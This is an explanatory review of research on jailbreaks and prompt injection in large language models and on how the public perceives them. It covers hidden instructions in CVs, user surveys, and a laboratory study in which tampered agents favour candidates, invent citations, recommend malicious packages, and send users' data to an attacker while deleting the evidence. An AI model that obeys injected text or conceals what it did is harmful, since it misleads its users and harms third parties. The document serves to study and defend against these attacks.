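# Public perception and communication of security vulnerabilities in large language models

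## What jailbreaks, prompt injection and severity mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI agents, which use tools such as a browser, an email account or a folder of files to take actions for a user. The companies that build these systems give them safeguards, which are the training, filters and rules meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions.

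People have found two broad ways to make large language models misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user phrases a request so that the model produces what its safeguards should block. In prompt injection, somebody writes text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, often planting it in a web page or email that an assistant will later process.

Neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection has a complete fix. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection research, that specialists broadly agree developers can contain prompt injection but cannot solve it. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have said so publicly since late 2025. Some of the risk therefore falls on people who did not build the systems, such as someone deciding whether an agent may open their inbox or a manager buying a tool to screen job applicants. Their decisions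 depend on what they think the flaws are and how serious they consider them, and the terms they get from specialists are less settled than they seem.

### One stream of text

Suppose an online shop puts a chatbot on its site. The shop's developers write standing instructions, called a system prompt, that tell the chatbot to be polite, talk only about the shop's products, and never promise a refund. When a customer types a question, the software may fetch outside material to help with the answer, such as a product page or reviews. Before the model computes anything, the software joins the instructions, the question and any fetched material into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers. The model then calculates a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

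Damianakis and Psounis write this input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the outside data. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. Damianakis and Psounis also compile a ranking of authority from the documents of several AI companies. In this ranking, the provider's system prompt has full authority, a developer's instructions have high authority, an end user's message has medium authority, and web pages, retrieved documents and tool output have none.

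Developers try to train LLMs to follow that ranking, but nothing in an LLM's design enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post by David C, a technical director there, explains that an LLM makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a prompt asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained a conflicting instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instead. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the developer Simon Willison (2022) argued that this was a security flaw and proposed naming it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs a visitor's typed input as a command. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan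 Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection".

Putting markers around the outside text does not reliably prevent prompt injection, although a training course made in partnership with OpenAI recommended it in 2023. Willison (2025) demonstrated this in the series of posts *Prompt injection*, explaining that the markers end up as tokens in the same sequence as the text they surround. Markers may also fail because models infer who is speaking partly from the style of a passage, according to research that Willison described in June 2026.

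A chatbot can follow instructions in the text it retrieves even when no attacker put them there. In 2024 a programmer built a demonstration chatbot that looked up answers in the documentation of one of Willison's software tools. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because the closest match in the documentation was a sample command that told a model to play a gerbil, and the chatbot followed it.

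### Who attacks and who gets hurt

Prompt injection is direct when the application's user types the overriding text, and indirect when a third party places that text in content the model will process. Asking who writes the text, whose rule it breaks and who is harmed makes it easier to distinguish both forms from a jailbreak.

| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
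| Who writes the text | The user | The user | A third party, through a web page, email or document |
| Whose rule breaks | The model maker's safety rules | The application developer's instructions | The instructions of the user or the application |
| Who is likely to be harmed | Whoever the user turns the output against; the company's reputation | The business that runs the application | The user, or others who depend on the result |

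In a jailbreak, a user gets a chatbot to do something it would otherwise refuse, for example by trying different pretexts until it explains how to make something dangerous. The user is the attacker, and any victim is someone else. In a March 2024 post, Willison judged that the most common damage was the "screenshot attack", in which somebody publishes an embarrassing output, and he knew of no real crime that had depended on a jailbreak. Models have become far more capable in the more than two years since. The stakes are also higher for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats safeguards across most requests in a harmful domain, because anyone who learns the method can use it.

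David C gives an example of indirect prompt injection in which a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs against a job description. One applicant adds text, hidden from human readers, that tells the model to recommend them. The applicant never touches the recruiter's system. The attack misleads the recruiter, who is the system's user, and puts the other applicants at a disadvantage. It breaks no safety rule, and a filter that looks for dangerous content would not be expected to stop a harmless sentence like "Invite this candidate".

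Real job applicants do this. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London who added hidden instructions to his CV and received five interview invitations within days. At least one recruiter found the text and rejected him. Another recruiter, Natalie Park, told the newspaper that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects those candidates.

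One man's five invitations are weak evidence, since he might have received them anyway. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested the effect in a controlled experiment. Two models ranked ten invented CVs for an IT support job, over a hundred rounds, with a sentence added to one of the CVs. When the ten candidates were equally qualified, the sentence raised its candidate by about four places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, whether it praised the candidate or gave the model an order. With GPT-4o-mini, praise raised the candidate by 0.6 places and an order by 2.4.

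The researchers then made half the pool more experienced than the other half. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an instruction in a less experienced candidate's CV raised that candidate 6.5 places. In a strict ranking, a candidate can move up only if another moves down. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick and nearly disappeared once most of them did. The experiment used one job description and two models, neither among the strongest of late 2026, so it shows that the mechanism works but gives much less evidence about the size of the effect in a real hiring system.

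The best figures on how common prompt injection is in CVs come from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They ran a detector over 196,682 real CVs that the recruiting company hireEZ had collected between 2019 and 2025, and it flagged 2,030, or about 1%. They regard that as a lower bound because the detector misses some cases. However, their manual checks suggest that about one in seven flags was a false alarm, so the true rate could as easily be slightly below 1% as above it.

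In over 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text listed extra skills or work experience and gave no instructions. Applicants presumably added it to satisfy keyword searches, and some were doing so in 2019, before LLM screening was common. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" but still count it as prompt injection.

That choice of label affected how the study was presented to the public. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a news article from Duke University, where two of the researchers work, Kingery (2026) reports that at least 1% of the CVs contained hidden instructions designed to trick the AI. By the researchers' own breakdown, roughly 140 CVs did, or 0.07%. Kingery also describes a quickly accelerating trend, with numbers up sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The count rose because hireEZ was handling many more CVs, but the share of CVs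 with hidden text fell from around 1.5% to about 1% over the same months. Kingery does note that the researchers did not test whether the hidden text worked, and that some applicants may have used a template without knowing what was in it.

### Why specialists disagree about the terms

Many security professionals treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Akamai, an internet security company, uses the heading "Direct Prompt Injection (Jailbreaking)" in its advice to businesses. According to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, by the vendor Pillar Security, two standard references do much the same: the 2025 list of top LLM risks from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software flaws, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the American research organisation MITRE. Pillar Security acknowledges that the grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through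 crafted input.

Confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection can lead people to buy products that don't protect them. Willison gives the example of a filter trained on known jailbreaks, which may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through a request that an assistant forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. He also complains that people who dislike safety filters dismiss prompt injection as a dispute about censorship, when the issue is whether an outsider can get at their email.

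Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, an article for the teaching site Learn Prompting, that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X persuaded him that the two are distinct problems.

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections most clearly. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to get content the model learned to refuse. They define an injection by its mechanism, in which attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. A trick that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is therefore an injection but not a jailbreak. The reverse is true of a pretext that gets a forbidden answer from a bare model, with no system prompt to override.

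Many attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025), a survey from McGill University, treats the two as a single overlapping class and describes jailbreaking as "goal-oriented" manipulation that often uses prompt injection. If jailbreaking names a purpose and prompt injection a technique, listing them as parallel kinds of attack is a category mistake. The overlap also makes the terms hard for ordinary users to apply. Companies train some safety rules into the model and write others into the system prompt. Coaxing the model into breaking a rule is a jailbreak in either case, but it is also a prompt injection if the rule is in the system prompt, and the user cannot see where the rule is.

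Others define prompt injection much more narrowly or broadly. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injections as malicious instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails or other sources. This description covers only the indirect form. Baxi and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include self-praise that adds no new qualifications, which a candidate could print in full view.

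Even with an agreed definition, wording alone cannot identify an injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to an address below. If a user wants the document summarised, an agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection. If the user has asked the agent to carry out what the document requests, sending it is correct. Whether the sender is a colleague or a stranger can also matter. Chang and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a family of attacks that differ in which defences can stop them. A layperson therefore has no telltale phrase to watch for, as there might be in a clumsy scam email.

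### Severity and perceived risk

These labels don't show how dangerous a flaw is. Severity is an assessor's judgement of how much harm a vulnerability can do and how easily, and security teams have formal scores for it. It depends heavily on what the system can access. Willison points out that an injection into a translation app might make it talk like a pirate, while the same weakness in an assistant with access to email could expose password reset emails.

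Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a person believes a harm to be, which often differs from what assessors conclude. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as relatively minor so often arouse strong public concern. They argued that a hazard's effect on society also depends on psychological, social and cultural processes that expert assessments leave out.

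*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) examines how people judge hazardous activities and technologies. People perceive more risk when they dread a hazard or find it unfamiliar. They tend to dread hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal, involuntary or hard to reduce. Unfamiliar hazards include those that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Teaching notes on the paper from Sacramento State's *Honors 101* give nuclear power as an example of a dreaded hazard and X-rays as one that people do not dread. They list genetically engineered food as unfamiliar and bees as familiar.

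Slovic's hazards did not include software, so applying his findings to LLMs is conjecture. Indirect prompt injection has most of the traits of an unfamiliar hazard, since it is new and invisible to the person exposed. A jailbreak that might help somebody build a weapon has the traits of a dreaded one. If the pattern carries over, the public could worry more about jailbreaks than about injections, the reverse of Willison's 2024 ranking. However, people could at least rate Slovic's unfamiliar hazards when a researcher named them, while somebody who has never heard of prompt injection may have no perception of its risk at all.

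Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each covers a different part of them. Surveys and interviews record what users say they know and some of their mental models, meaning their ideas of how a system behaves and what can go wrong with it. Laboratory studies observe how people respond to staged attacks, which may differ from what they say. Explanatory texts show which comparisons specialists offer the public, but not how readers interpret them. Specialists also produce severity scores, disclosure reports and tests of attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Researchers have analysed news and social media coverage, and the June 2026 dispute over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, makes it possible to follow the public argument over a single flaw. Framing experiments test how the choice of words, emphasis or comparison affects people's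 responses. Because they randomly assign people to different versions, they are the only kind of evidence here that can isolate the effect of wording on perceived risk.

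## Surveys and interviews on what users know and do

The most detailed figures on what ordinary chatbot users do come from the UK. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% (1,166 people) used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week and were invited to fill in a longer questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert removed anyone who rushed, failed a check question or turned out not to use chatbots, which left 906 regular users. Of these, 601 used a chatbot at work and 763 in their free time, and many did both.

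The 906 respondents represent regular users rather than the British public. People who answer online questionnaires for money may also be more comfortable with technology than other regular users, which could raise some of the figures.

### Habits that expose people to prompt injection

Grosse and Ebert asked about two habits that matter for indirect prompt injection: giving a chatbot content that somebody else wrote, and connecting it to other programs.

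| | At work (601 users) | In leisure time (763 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded content they had not created | 39% | 35% |
| Gave the chatbot access to other programs | 24% | 16% |
| Did both | 12% | 8% |

Some users had connected sensitive programs. At work, 8% of users had connected their calendar and 6% their email, and the figures for leisure use were similar.

Most of this activity is probably harmless. A colleague's report or a friend's photograph counts as content the user did not create. Grosse and Ebert asked about each habit separately, so the 12% who did both at work may never have done them in the same conversation. But a chatbot that searches the web reads strangers' pages without any upload, and its users may have answered no. The table therefore gives a rough count of people with habits that an attacker could use. Grosse and Ebert note that actual attacks seemed to be rare.

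Worry about security did not seem to make people more careful. Grosse and Ebert found that neither concern about privacy and security, self-rated skill with technology, nor long experience with chatbots predicted these habits. The only significant predictor of connecting programs at work was whether the employer allowed chatbots. The result is tentative because they measured concern with only two general agree-or-disagree statements.

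More than half of users (54%) also did not know whether the company uses what people type to improve the chatbot, and 77% were unsure whether they could opt out. But more than nine in ten people who used chatbots for work said they never gave a chatbot bank details, passwords or passport numbers.

### Trying to get past a refusal

Grosse and Ebert left the word "jailbreak" out of their questions because people can jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the term. They also rewrote the questions after three volunteers found an early version unclear. They first asked whether the chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. Of the 834 people who answered, 483 (58%) said this had never happened. Grosse and Ebert then asked the others whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused. Of these, 231 had tried, about half of them once and half several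 times.

Those 231 people are 28% of everyone who answered the question about refusals and 25% of the 906 regular users. If the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed, roughly one UK adult in eleven had tried to get round a refusal by mid-2024. Among the 338 people who had been refused and answered the follow-up question, the share was 68%. The overall figure is lower mainly because most users had never been refused.

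People could choose more than one of three listed motives. Of those who had tried, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 did it for fun, and 120 wanted the information. Two people wrote in other reasons. One was using AI to help write a book and needed a gory scene, and the other was sure that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

The category includes both somebody who rewords an innocent question after a mistaken refusal and somebody who wants instructions for a crime. Grosse and Ebert also counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and did not ask what people had tried. These choices probably make the figure too high as an estimate of how many people have deliberately defeated a safeguard. But the questionnaire could also have missed some of these people, because it asked the follow-up question only of those who reported a refusal, and someone who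 uses a pretext from the start may never see one.

Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" accurately describes what they found. They suggest that "exploring a new technology" fits most cases better, and that companies may not need to block all such attempts equally strictly. For example, a chatbot could offer an experimental mode with looser rules. However, they warn that playful attempts can still cause harm when an employer's chatbot has access to customer or payroll data, and that a company may struggle to tell play from a real attack.

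Men in the sample were about twice as likely as women to have tried (32% against 16%). People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But when Grosse and Ebert put the users' traits into a single statistical model, no trait predicted who had tried.

All of these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Grosse and Ebert kept the questionnaire anonymous to encourage honesty, and they chose self-reports because watching real conversations would invade people's privacy and staged sessions would be unnatural. Self-reports work reasonably well for deliberate acts, such as arguing with a chatbot that refuses a request, but less well for things people do without noticing. Grosse and Ebert give the example of a user who asks for advice about their depression without thinking of this as sharing sensitive data.

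Indirect prompt injection is even harder to study through surveys and interviews. The injected text is often hidden and the assistant may give no sign of having followed it, so victims may have nothing to report. A survey can count people whose habits put them at risk, but it will miss many people an attack has already affected. Laboratory studies can fill part of this gap, and in some, researchers have also recorded how participants react after carrying out a jailbreak.

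### From chatbots to agents

Grosse and Ebert ran their survey before AI agents were in wide use. In 2024, people usually gave a chatbot outside text by uploading it. An agent can fetch web pages and emails on its own and act on them, so using a single product can now combine the habits that Grosse and Ebert counted separately.

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own machines, where it can read files, execute commands, use online services and keep a memory between sessions. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw forums on Reddit, covering January to July 2026. They used two language models to pick out 1,218 posts that might concern security, then read those posts and kept the 162 that described a concrete problem.

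Fewer than 1% of the posts therefore described a security problem. The true share may be somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 of the rejected posts and found none that belonged in the study, but a check of that size could miss an error rate of 1%, or more than 200 overlooked posts. Even then, the share would stay below 2%. People can also worry about a risk without posting about it, so a low share does not prove a lack of concern.

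The people who did write about security often knew a lot about it. One post described an agent with a control interface open to outsiders, passwords stored as plain text, too little logging and no sandbox (a barrier between a program and the rest of the computer). Akhond and colleagues collected 543 pieces of advice from the comments, such as giving the agent as little access as possible, isolating it, and requiring a person to approve its actions. But people who install their own agent and discuss it online are enthusiasts, and probably know much more than someone whose employer has turned on an assistant in the office email system.

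Even professionals have only a partial view of what their agents do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed another 115. All had used agents such as Claude Code, which write and run code on a developer's computer and often ask permission before acting. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as file changes, logs and the agent's written reasoning. They were less sure how an agent made decisions, what it did with data and what else it did in the background.

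When an agent asked for permission, the practitioners considered how risky and far-reaching the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the tool and where it was running. They were most reluctant to allow access to sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. With these tests they would probably catch an injected instruction to delete a folder, but they might miss one that leads to a plausible step, such as installing an extra package during a programming job. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can be a sign of fatigue, so developers of these tools should not treat it as a stable preference.

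The interviewees came partly from the researchers' own professional network, and half of them worked in Sweden. The study asked about permissions in general and did not test whether anyone could spot an attack.

### How people picture the risk

For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who had used agents that operate a web browser or a computer screen. The researchers wanted to design a privacy tool and needed to know what users thought happened to their data.

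Many participants had no clear idea what happened to their data. Some assumed, without evidence, that the company stored it on its servers or used it to improve the product. They worried mostly about the company collecting their data. They feared that the agent might take screenshots containing names or passwords, and that the company might reuse or sell them. Several judged the risk by the company's reputation, bad experiences with similar software, or stories on social media.

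One participant imagined an outside attacker taking control of the browser, opening the user's email account and sending its contents elsewhere. An indirect prompt injection can have the same result, but the participant did not mention that text on a web page could redirect the agent.

The researchers asked mainly about data collection and privacy, so participants predictably talked mostly about companies. The group was also small and unusual, with 14 men and one woman, all with university degrees. If people like these have only vague ideas about agents, the general public's ideas are unlikely to be clearer.

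The researchers also count as a mistake some participants' belief that an agent could collect company files from their laptops. That belief may well be wrong for an agent confined to web pages, but it would be correct for one like OpenClaw, which can read local files. Users cannot easily form one accurate picture of "AI agents" when the products differ this much.

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed 21 people who had used ordinary chatbots for emotional support and found similar fears. Participants worried that someone might store, share or leak what they had confided, and they named risks ranging from unauthorised access by third parties to malicious hacking. These fears were about the exposure of their conversations and did not include someone influencing what the chatbot says or does next.

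In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed American home computer users and identified eight common ways of thinking about threats, four about viruses and four about hackers. People used them to decide which security advice to follow. For example, some believed that hackers only go after rich or important people, so they saw little need to protect themselves.

Wash also used the models to explain why botnets, networks of hijacked home computers, were so hard to eliminate. Criminals who run botnets often want an ordinary person's computer as a tool for attacking somebody else. Few of the people he interviewed had a model that included this kind of criminal, so precautions against such criminals made little sense to them.

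Indirect prompt injection may fall into a similar gap. People who think the main danger is a greedy or careless AI company can respond by choosing one with a good reputation, but a hostile email could misdirect that company's agent too. The comparison is only suggestive, since nobody has repeated Wash's work with prompt injection as the subject, and the people in the PrivWeb interviews were not describing how they respond to security advice.

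The largest collection of the public's own metaphors for AI comes from the United States. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 people a month, in 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They discarded answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They grouped similar answers with software, then merged the groups by hand into 20 main types.

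Participants most often compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%). Only 57 people, about 0.5%, compared it to a thief, usually because they thought AI itself copied other people's work or took their jobs. None of the 20 types of comparison was to a system that outsiders can trick into working against its user. The closest were the child, which learns from whoever is around it, and the mirror, which one participant explained by saying that AI repeats what people have told it.

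People also came to describe AI in more human terms. Cheng and colleagues measured this by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" to replace the word "AI" in each metaphor. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with friends, teachers and assistants became more common, while those with computers and search engines became rarer. The metaphors also suggested more warmth, by the researchers' measure, but slightly less competence.

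These answers are weak evidence about security knowledge. The researchers asked how AI works, not what could go wrong, and a person who knows about prompt injection could still call AI a tool. They collected the last answers in August 2024, so few participants would have had an agent in mind. The metaphors do show what comes to mind first, and they are related to trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, time and use of AI explained about 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI, and adding the metaphors and the qualities they implied raised this to 21%. The metaphors could affect trust, but people who already trust AI may also choose friendlier metaphors. Only experiments that vary the wording can separate these two explanations.

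### Whether people have heard of prompt injection

Most consumer polls about AI and security measure general worry. Georgia CEO's *Consumers Don't Fully Trust AI* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company F-Secure, in which 80% of consumers were worried about using AI tools and 43% would use AI for help with cyber security. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 23% are worried about AI tools but would still use one for security help. PPC Land's *81 of consumers fear ai data access but daily use keeps climbing* covers a poll of 1,448 Americans by the browser company Shift, which found that 32% use AI every day.

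Polls like these are weak evidence about public views of jailbreaks and prompt injection. F-Secure sells security products and used its findings to advise digital service providers to increase sales by building customer relationships around security, so it had a reason to ask questions that produce high levels of worry and to publicise the highest. Shift weighted its sample to match the American population, so sampling may not be its main weakness. The larger problem in both polls is that a word like "worried" covers everything from job losses to data leaks, so we cannot tell from the figures how many people had a security flaw in mind.

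Surveys by organizations with no product to sell can have the same problem. In the 2025 edition of the yearly report *Oh Behave!*, the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance found that 63% of respondents were concerned about AI-related cybercrime. The detailed answers are about criminals who use AI to impersonate people or write convincing scams, which can happen even if the AI has no security flaw. Academic surveys often focus on privacy instead. For *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users recruited through social media and personal contacts. They found that few read privacy policies, but they did not ask about attacks.

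In March 2026, Japan's government-backed Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) surveyed 2,000 people who use AI at work about their attitudes to explanations of AI. *AIの動作・分析・利用等の説明に関する意識調査* (2026) found that workers in their twenties attached less importance than other age groups to explanations of misuse and security risks, although they were the most likely to regularly use AI that sorts or classifies things. The agency does not know why, but these workers may care less about the risks or feel that they already understand them.

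No published survey of the general public seems to have asked whether people have heard of prompt injection or can define it. The closest by method is *Von Malware bis Passkey* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,005 people in Germany from spring 2026, published by the industry association Bitkom. Three quarters of respondents said they could explain "cyberattack", 43% "phishing" and 35% "malware". Bitkom did not report results for prompt injection. Phishing has been a common threat for decades, so the share who could explain prompt injection is almost certainly well below 43%. Nobody checked the respondents' explanations, so even the 43% may be too high.

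Another German survey, the Cybersecurity Monitor 2026, described the attack without naming it. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the police crime prevention programme commissioned the representative survey of more than 3,000 people, according to heise online's *AI fraud*. ap Verlag's *KI-Betrug im Netz* reports that only 38% thought it possible that criminals could manipulate an AI program into passing on sensitive data, and 40% thought it conceivable that criminals put invisible instructions for AI systems into documents, although both are technically possible.

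These figures probably overstate how many people knew about prompt injection beforehand. A respondent who had never heard of hidden instructions could still find the idea plausible once somebody described it, especially in a survey about online fraud. The 40% is also close to Bitkom's 43% for phishing, a far more familiar threat, so many of those answers may be guesses. heise online reports that only a minority know of the danger from hidden instructions, but respondents said only whether they could imagine it.

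## Laboratory studies of people facing attacks

Researchers can stage attacks in the laboratory instead of relying on self-reports. They give people a task, tamper with the assistant, and record whether anyone notices.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, ran the largest of these studies, with 303 people recruited through Prolific. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which people complete realistic tasks with an AI agent's help. A participant might play a manager choosing between job candidates, with a chat window and a set of CVs, or work through a simulated email inbox. The researchers secretly compromised the agent through what it read, what it remembered or the tools it used. They call the result "agent-mediated deception" because the attacker manipulates the agent, whose work then misleads the person relying on it.

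| Task | Where the problem entered | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | What it read | Put an odd foreign spelling in a letter |
| Choose a job candidate | What it read | Favoured one candidate on false grounds |
| Write a medical report | What it read | Reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a programmer's code | What it read | Gave a flawed assessment |
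| Answer a question by web search | What it read | Stopped searching and invented citations |
| Recommend a software package | What it remembered | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | What it remembered | Put the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | What it remembered | Sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the evidence |
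| Compare transport options | The tools it used | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

Not all nine tasks involve an attack. The agent that reveals the heart surgery does so because it fails to keep two tasks apart, without anyone attacking it. The email task is a clear case of indirect prompt injection, although Li and colleagues list it under memory.

Each participant did three of the tasks in about 40 minutes. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tampering succeeded 98.9% of the time in trial runs, so nearly every participant used an agent that misbehaved. For each task, participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. They counted an attack as correctly identified only if the participant could also describe how it worked.

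### How the headline figures fit together

Li and colleagues emphasise that 75.3% of participants felt confident they could spot problems with AI, while only 8.6% perceived the attacks and 2.7% correctly identified them. These percentages come from different groups and measure different things.

The 75.3% figure is based on all 303 participants, who rated their confidence in noticing errors or unexpected behaviour in AI output generally before they started. Someone can reasonably feel able to catch a wrong date without claiming to detect hidden tampering. Confident and less confident participants noticed problems at almost the same rate.

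The 8.6% and 2.7% figures cover only participants who received the weakest of three warnings, a disclaimer at the start. The three group sizes are 101, 103 and 99 in the paper's text but 183, 60 and 60 in its tables. Only the sizes in the tables fit the overall rate of 14.1%.

The 8.6% is almost certainly a share of tasks, although the abstract describes it as a share of participants. No whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%, but 47 of their 549 tasks is 8.6%. Overall, the 303 participants noticed something in 128 of 909 tasks. Li and colleagues also classify 85 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. This share is about three times the figure in the abstract.

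Some of that suspicion may have been misplaced. Li and colleagues had no control group working with an untampered agent, so we cannot tell how many people would have reported something odd, or answered "unsure", when nothing was wrong. The 2.7% figure may be too low, because people can sensibly reject a strange result without knowing what caused it. In the disclaimer group, the share of tasks in which people had well-founded suspicions is probably between 2.7% and 8.6%.

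Some of the tampering was also hard to see. An odd spelling in a cover letter looks like a typo, and participants could detect the extra $10 only by checking the fare elsewhere. Missing the false score in the medical report was a more serious failure, because participants could have checked it against the patient's answers. They noticed a problem in only 7.3% of the medical report tasks.

Participants rated the medical attack as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise a risky task but don't act more carefully. However, their published sample questionnaire, for the cover-letter task, describes the tampering before asking for the severity rating. If the other questionnaires did the same, the ratings measure how bad people considered an attack after hearing about it, not what they thought while working. Participants who completed a questionnaire between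 tasks would also have been on their guard during the next one, which makes the low rates more striking.

### What the warnings did

Li and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three warnings. The first was a single disclaimer at the start, like the notices on many chatbots that AI can make mistakes. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every reply from the agent. The third was an alert that appeared when the output was suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it. The table shows the share of tasks in which people noticed something. "Professionals" are participants with advanced IT or coding expertise.

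| Warning | Everyone | Professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 24% of participants noticed the opening disclaimer. The more intrusive warnings worked better, and the alert also raised the rate of correct identification from 2.7% to 17.2%. Even so, participants who saw the alert noticed nothing unusual in three quarters of their tasks.

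The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. It raised the rate of noticing from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. For travel and email, which took more effort to check, the rate reached only 15%. If the sizes in the paper's tables are right, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people and 40% is eight. The tasks could easily rank differently in a larger study.

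The alert also had an advantage over a real product, because the researchers had planted the attacks and knew when to expect suspicious output. A company's software would have to detect attacks itself, and it would miss some and raise false alarms about harmless work. The experiment included no harmless tasks, so we cannot tell whether the alert made people better at recognising attacks or just more willing to report that something looked wrong.

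Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often trusted AI more afterwards. An IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after security. Three tasks that appeared to go well could also have raised their trust, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two causes because every group received a warning.

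Li and colleagues argue that people value a warning that interrupts them, since the alert group rated the experience highly. But within that group, people who missed the attacks gave higher ratings (an average of 4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed one (3.96). Companies that judge warnings by customer satisfaction could therefore choose a design that reassures people without protecting them.

### Why people missed the attacks

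From participants' comments and behaviour, Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thinking that led people to miss attacks:

- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrated so hard on finishing the job that they had no attention left for security.
- Partial verification: they checked the first few results and trusted the rest if those were right.
- Utility override: they knew about a risk but accepted it because the agent was so useful.
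- Transparency preference: they took a warning as evidence that the system was trustworthy.
- Algorithmic adherence: they assumed that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- Vigilance degradation: they became less careful after good experiences.

Li and colleagues suggest that these patterns build on one another. A person finds the agent useful, checks it less, sees no problems, and eventually stops using their own judgement. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from comments by different people. Each participant spent less than half an hour on the tasks, and the researchers did not track how participants' checking changed over weeks of use.

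Participants who reported low trust in the agent's output during a task noticed something odd in 23% of cases, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that scepticism protects people, but noticing something odd could also have lowered participants' trust.

Professionals did slightly worse than other participants under every warning, which Li and colleagues call the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that professionals focus on the quality of the agent's output and assume it reached the result honestly. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals in the disclaimer group noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others.

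The evidence that professionals generally notice less than other people is weak. Across all three warnings, professionals noticed something in about 12% of their tasks and other participants in about 15%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals were mainly IT specialists, so the result may not apply to doctors or recruiters, but it suggests that technical knowledge gave little protection.

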